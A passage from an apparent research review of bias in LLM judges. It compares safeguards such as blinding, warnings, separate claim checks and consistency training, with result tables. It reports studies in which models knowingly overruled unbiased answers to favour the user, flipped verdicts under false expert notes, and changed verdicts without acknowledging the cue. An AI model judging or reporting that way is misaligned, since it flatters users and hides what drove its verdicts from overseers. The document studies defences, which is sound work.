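Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer and overruled it. The models had no good reason to treat the two kinds of answer differently. The copy had read the same two accounts and was missing only the fact of which party was the user. When the model was told to answer as if it didn't know this, the copy's answer was exactly what the user had asked for.

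But the results don't show that the models overruled the copy knowingly. The label identifying the user was still in the prompt when the model made its final choice, and could have biased that choice as it had biased the original one. A model that combined the copy's answer with an existing bias towards the user would produce the same results.

Under either explanation, an operator who can obtain a blinded verdict should record it as the verdict rather than pass it back to a judge that has seen the cue.

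*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers a similar argument for hiding who produced an item. In blind evaluation, most judges scored their own selections higher, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Adding labels then created a bias. Most commonly, judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, whoever had produced it.

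Neither study tested cases where the operator signals a preferred verdict. Blinding should still work in those cases, because it deletes the signal whatever its content.

### Four safeguards for a judge with tools

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards meant to protect a judge that still sees the cue. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the cue was the false note from an expert that had overturned many of its correct verdicts.

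- A warning added one line to the standing instructions. It told the judge that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- An evidence checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each one.
- A set of written lessons, which the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs, told it to verify claims and to stick to the literal requirements.
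- A second pass, without tools, reviewed each failing verdict and overturned it if the judge had cited no specific failure.

| Safeguard | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68% |
| Written lessons | 8% | 13% | 72% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the flip rates, assuming that the judge is right 75% of the time without a note, which was roughly Sonnet's accuracy in the main experiment. The flip rates without a safeguard differ somewhat from the 11% and 33% in that experiment, so the accuracy figures are only a guide.

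Brown and colleagues emphasise that the safeguards that prevented the most harmful flips also removed the most helpful ones. The warning cut helpful flips by 18 percentage points and harmful flips by 13. But the judge started with about three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, so per 100 items the warning would save about 10 correct verdicts and lose about 5 corrections. This would bring accuracy nearly back to what it was without the note.

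The warning may work less well against other kinds of cue. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning and the lessons knowing that the cue would be an authority's verdict, and they describe the results as an optimistic bound. A remark that managers hope for few violations is neither an earlier review nor a stated outcome, so a judge could follow the warning exactly and still let the remark influence its judgment.

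The second pass reviews only failing verdicts, so it can't catch cases where the judge passes bad work after a false assurance. The evidence checklist was also a weak defence, as one might expect for a judge whose most common failure was trusting too much.

A demanding checklist might also make a judge fail more work even when there is no cue, so an operator should test each safeguard with and without a cue.

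### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao compared eight ways of presenting notes to models that audit code for security flaws. They wanted one that would keep models from simply accepting false assurances while still letting them use true notes. Their first success was less effective than it looked.

The best of the first four methods reworded each assurance, such as "this index is checked", as a report from the tool that the model had to verify. With this method, the DeepSeek chat model detected 82% of vulnerable functions, up from 64%. But Liu and Gao had chosen the method because it did best on those same functions. On new functions, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant.

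The researchers then compared further methods on a separate development set and committed to the best one and a prediction before running the method once on unseen functions. It used two calls. The first checked every claim in the notes against the code, quoted the deciding line and marked the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The second carried out the audit, with the refuted claims listed separately as contradicted by the code.

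| Method and model | Functions | Detection with false assurances | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, DeepSeek | Those used to choose it | 64% to 82% | 16 gained, 1 lost |
| New wording, DeepSeek | New | 38% to 45% | 10 gained, 5 lost (p = 0.30) |
| Separate check, DeepSeek | Those used to choose it | 59% to 72% | 18 gained, 5 lost |
| Separate check, DeepSeek | New | 54% to 66% | 23 gained, 6 lost (p = 0.002) |
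| Separate check, Qwen-Plus | New | 78% to 84% | 15 gained, 7 lost (p = 0.13) |

DeepSeek's 12-point gain is the best-supported result for any safeguard applied to a judge that still sees the cue, because the researchers specified their prediction in advance. The method left DeepSeek's accuracy with true notes unchanged. Qwen-Plus gained only 6 points, and its detection with true notes fell by 5 points, though neither change was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for the two gains (5 to 19 points and −1 to 13 points) overlap considerably, so the results don't show that the method works for one model and fails for the other.

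The gain also comes entirely from vulnerable functions. A list of refuted assurances indicates that a safety check is missing, which makes the auditor more likely to flag the function, and flagging was always correct on this set. Accuracy with true notes didn't change, which suggests that the method didn't simply make DeepSeek more likely to flag functions in general. A fuller test would also give the auditor false assurances about functions that are safe for some other reason.

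Several simpler methods had little effect. Telling models to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised detection by 11 points on the first set, but the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Printing the line of code that a note cited didn't help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Models apparently needed a separate request to compare the note with the code.

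Deleting every assurance didn't help against the false ones either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. The lack of improvement isn't clear evidence against blinding, because the false assurances had replaced true warnings, which deletion didn't restore. Deleting only the refuted claims raised detection by 6 points on the development set, about half the gain from leaving them in and marking them as refuted.

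### Judging first and seeing the context later

Cognitive forcing, in which people must make their own decision before seeing an AI's advice, is a counterpart to forensic sequential unmasking. Liu and Gao cite research in which it reduced people's reliance on wrong advice.

Liu and Gao tried this by having a model audit the code without notes and then reconsider with them. They told it to keep its first verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason to change. Accuracy with true notes rose by 5 points, and no other method made true notes measurably more useful. Detection with false assurances also rose by about 5 points, but that was too little to count as a reliable gain. They tested this method only on the development set, so the gains may shrink on new functions, as they did with the new wording.

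The procedure is more informative if the operator saves both verdicts. The first is fully blinded, because the model has not yet read the notes. If the second differs, a reviewer can see what changed and which note the model relied on.

### Other safeguards from the laboratory

Counterbalancing means presenting each version of a biasing feature equally often, so that its effects cancel in the average. With people, this usually requires dividing participants into groups, because people remember cases they have already judged. A model can judge both versions of the same case in fresh calls, as Christian and Mazor had it do when they swapped the user's side. Averaging the two answers estimates the model's judgment of the dispute itself.

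Counterbalancing is better at revealing an operator's influence than at removing it, because the effects cancel only if the opposing cues are equally strong. Being the user and being the other party are exact opposites, but a hope for few violations has no exact opposite. Shahriar and colleagues' remark about delays had a large effect, while its counterpart about missed flaws had almost none, so averaging the two would still leave detection about 12 points too low.

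A cover story gives participants a false purpose for a study so that they don't guess the real one. No trial described here has tested one on a model judge, and there are reasons to doubt it would help. Lynch and colleagues found that judges changed their labels according to what they believed the labels were for, so a false purpose could become a new cue. A model might also recognise the story as a test. Operators seldom need a cover story, because they can give the judge its rules and leave the purpose out.

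Judging each item in a fresh call, which has no human equivalent, stops earlier verdicts and corrections from influencing later ones. But every call repeats the standing instructions, including any hint about the preferred answer, so the operator also needs to remove the hint.

How well human review corrects for a biased judge depends on what the reviewer sees. Liu and Gao cite a systematic review of clinical software which found that wrong advice leads people to make errors they might otherwise avoid. A judge's verdict also serves as advice to the reviewer, and it usually comes with a plausible explanation. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges often changed their verdicts without acknowledging the cue, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation is unlikely to notice the cue's influence. It is better for reviewers to label a random sample before they see the judge's verdicts, and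 without knowing which result the company hopes for.

### Where blinding leaks or removes too much

The marketplace could follow forensic laboratories and have someone other than the judge redact the managers' brief. One employee would receive the brief and pass on the rules, definitions and any deliberate threshold, but not the remark about the quarterly total. Christian and Mazor's models often left pronouns in their redacted prompts, so the employee shouldn't have the judge redact the brief without checking the result.

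Even careful redaction can leave clues to the preferred answer. A rubric with 20 ways to fail a listing and none to pass it suggests that someone wants violations found. The item being judged may also contain a cue, such as a seller's claim that the marketplace has already approved the product. Deleting that claim would change the item, but the operator can tell the judge to treat the claim as part of the listing and check it.

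An operator can adapt Orne's non-experiment to test for leaks. The operator writes two sets of prompts, one from a brief expressing hope for few violations and one from a brief expressing hope for many, and redacts both sets. A fresh copy of the model then reads each redacted prompt and guesses which verdict the operator wants. If it guesses right on about half of 100 prompts, the redaction has probably worked. If it guesses right on 65, something in the prompts still reveals the operator's preference, though that doesn't prove the verdicts will shift.

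Redaction can also remove information that the judge needs. A seller's country, for example, might be hidden to prevent prejudice, even though it can determine which safety rules apply. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact. The test that separates instructions from demand cues also applies to redaction. The judge should see any fact that would change the correct verdict under the written rules.

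### Blinding or calibrated use of context

Brown and colleagues argue against blinding as a general solution. They want a judge to be calibrated, crediting a reviewer's note only when its own investigation supports the note. Their evidence is that, without safeguards, the expert's note led the judge to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, and some of these corrections were justified.

In one case, an agent claimed the film director Ari Aster had included *Fanny and Alexander* in a published list of favourites. The web page blocked automated visitors. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. When given a note that requirements were unmet, it found an archived copy of the page that did not list the film, and correctly failed the work. In Brown and colleagues' classification, the judge investigated better in this way in 33% of helpful flips, deferred to a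 note that happened to be right in 29%, and weighed the same evidence differently in 38%.

Other attempts to make models resist cues have had a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models followed users less often, but they also followed reliable sources such as textbooks and tools less often. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for small open ones).

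Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers under such objections 33 percentage points less often, but it also became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence.

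The trade-off between resisting pressure and responding to evidence is common but not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama better at both. Even when Ma and colleagues trained models on both goals together, they failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Consistency training is the training method closest to blinding. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes how developers record a model's answer to a prompt without a cue, add a cue, and train the model to give the same answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of this method on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B".

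All four versions made the models follow wrong hints less, but correct hints lost about as much influence. The training rewards this, because a model can match its earlier answer by ignoring the hint. The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect, whereas deleting a hint works wherever it appears.

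Brown and colleagues tested cues that can contain evidence, such as a reviewer's note. The note can be right, and a judge that never sees it can't learn from it. Their argument against blinding doesn't extend to a cue such as a manager's hope for few violations, which is not evidence about any listing and can be hidden from the judge without reducing accuracy.

For a note that does contain evidence, the best choice depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with the judge. Call that share q. Compared with leaving the judge unprotected, the change in accuracy on these items is:

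(1 − q) × fall in harmful flips − q × fall in helpful flips

Removing the note prevents all the flips, so with Brown and colleagues' figures the change is (1 − q) × 18 − q × 30 percentage points, which is positive when q is below about 38%. The one-line warning helps when q is below about 42%, but removing the note is better than the warning when q is below about 29%. In the experiment, q was about 25%, so removing the note was the best option there.

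A competent reviewer might well be right in more than 42% of disagreements, and both safeguards would then do more harm than good. These thresholds come from one judge and assume that its flip rates wouldn't change if the notes were better. An operator can estimate how often its own reviewers are right (q) from a sample of disagreements that someone else has settled.

The operator can also use the reviewer's note without showing it to the judge. The operator can record the judge's blinded verdict with a probability, then combine it with the note outside the model, using Bayes' rule and the reviewer's known error rates. This weights the note according to the reviewer's accuracy, but the judge no longer sees a note that sometimes prompts it to investigate better. To recover some of that benefit, the operator could send every disagreement back to the judge for a second look, mixed with some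 agreements, without revealing what the reviewer concluded. None of the trials described here tested this combination on a model judge.

Of the safeguards that have passed a test on new data, separate checking comes closest to calibration. It suits specific claims, such as that a seller's certificate is valid. It helps less when an expert gives only a verdict, because checking the verdict means judging the whole item again.

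| Safeguard | Evidence from people | Evidence from models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue before the call | Unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment benefits by 36% on average | Deleted text can't affect the answer; in Christian and Mazor, models that had seen the cue could not reproduce their blinded answers | Somebody must redact the prompt; any real evidence in the cue is lost |
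| Instruction to ignore or distrust the cue | Hindsight bias persists despite instructions | Harmful flips fell from 18% to 5% in Brown and colleagues; one instruction turned GPT-4.1 against the user; Liu and Gao's best wording failed to replicate | Almost free to run, but helpful flips fell from 30% to 12% |
| Separate check of each claim | People rely less on wrong AI advice when its explanation is easy to verify | Detection rose by 12 points for one model and by 6 (not significant) for another | Twice as many calls; needs specific claims |
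| Judging before seeing context | Deciding first reduces reliance on wrong AI advice | Accuracy with true notes rose by 5 points, with little protection against false ones; development set only | A second call for each item |
| Fresh calls | None; people remember earlier cases | Earlier verdicts can change later ones | The operator must resend the instructions with each item |
| Counterbalancing | Opposing requests put bounds on demand effects | Revealed bias towards the user; opposing cues may not cancel | At least two calls for each item |
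| Cover story | Participants may still guess the purpose | No trial on a judge | A false purpose may become a new cue |
| Blind human review of a sample | Wrong advice from software leads reviewers into errors | Judges often don't mention the cue, so reading their reasons isn't enough | Staff time |
| Training to ignore cues | None | Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones in Gupta, Zhang and Jin | Retraining; weaker when the hint moves |
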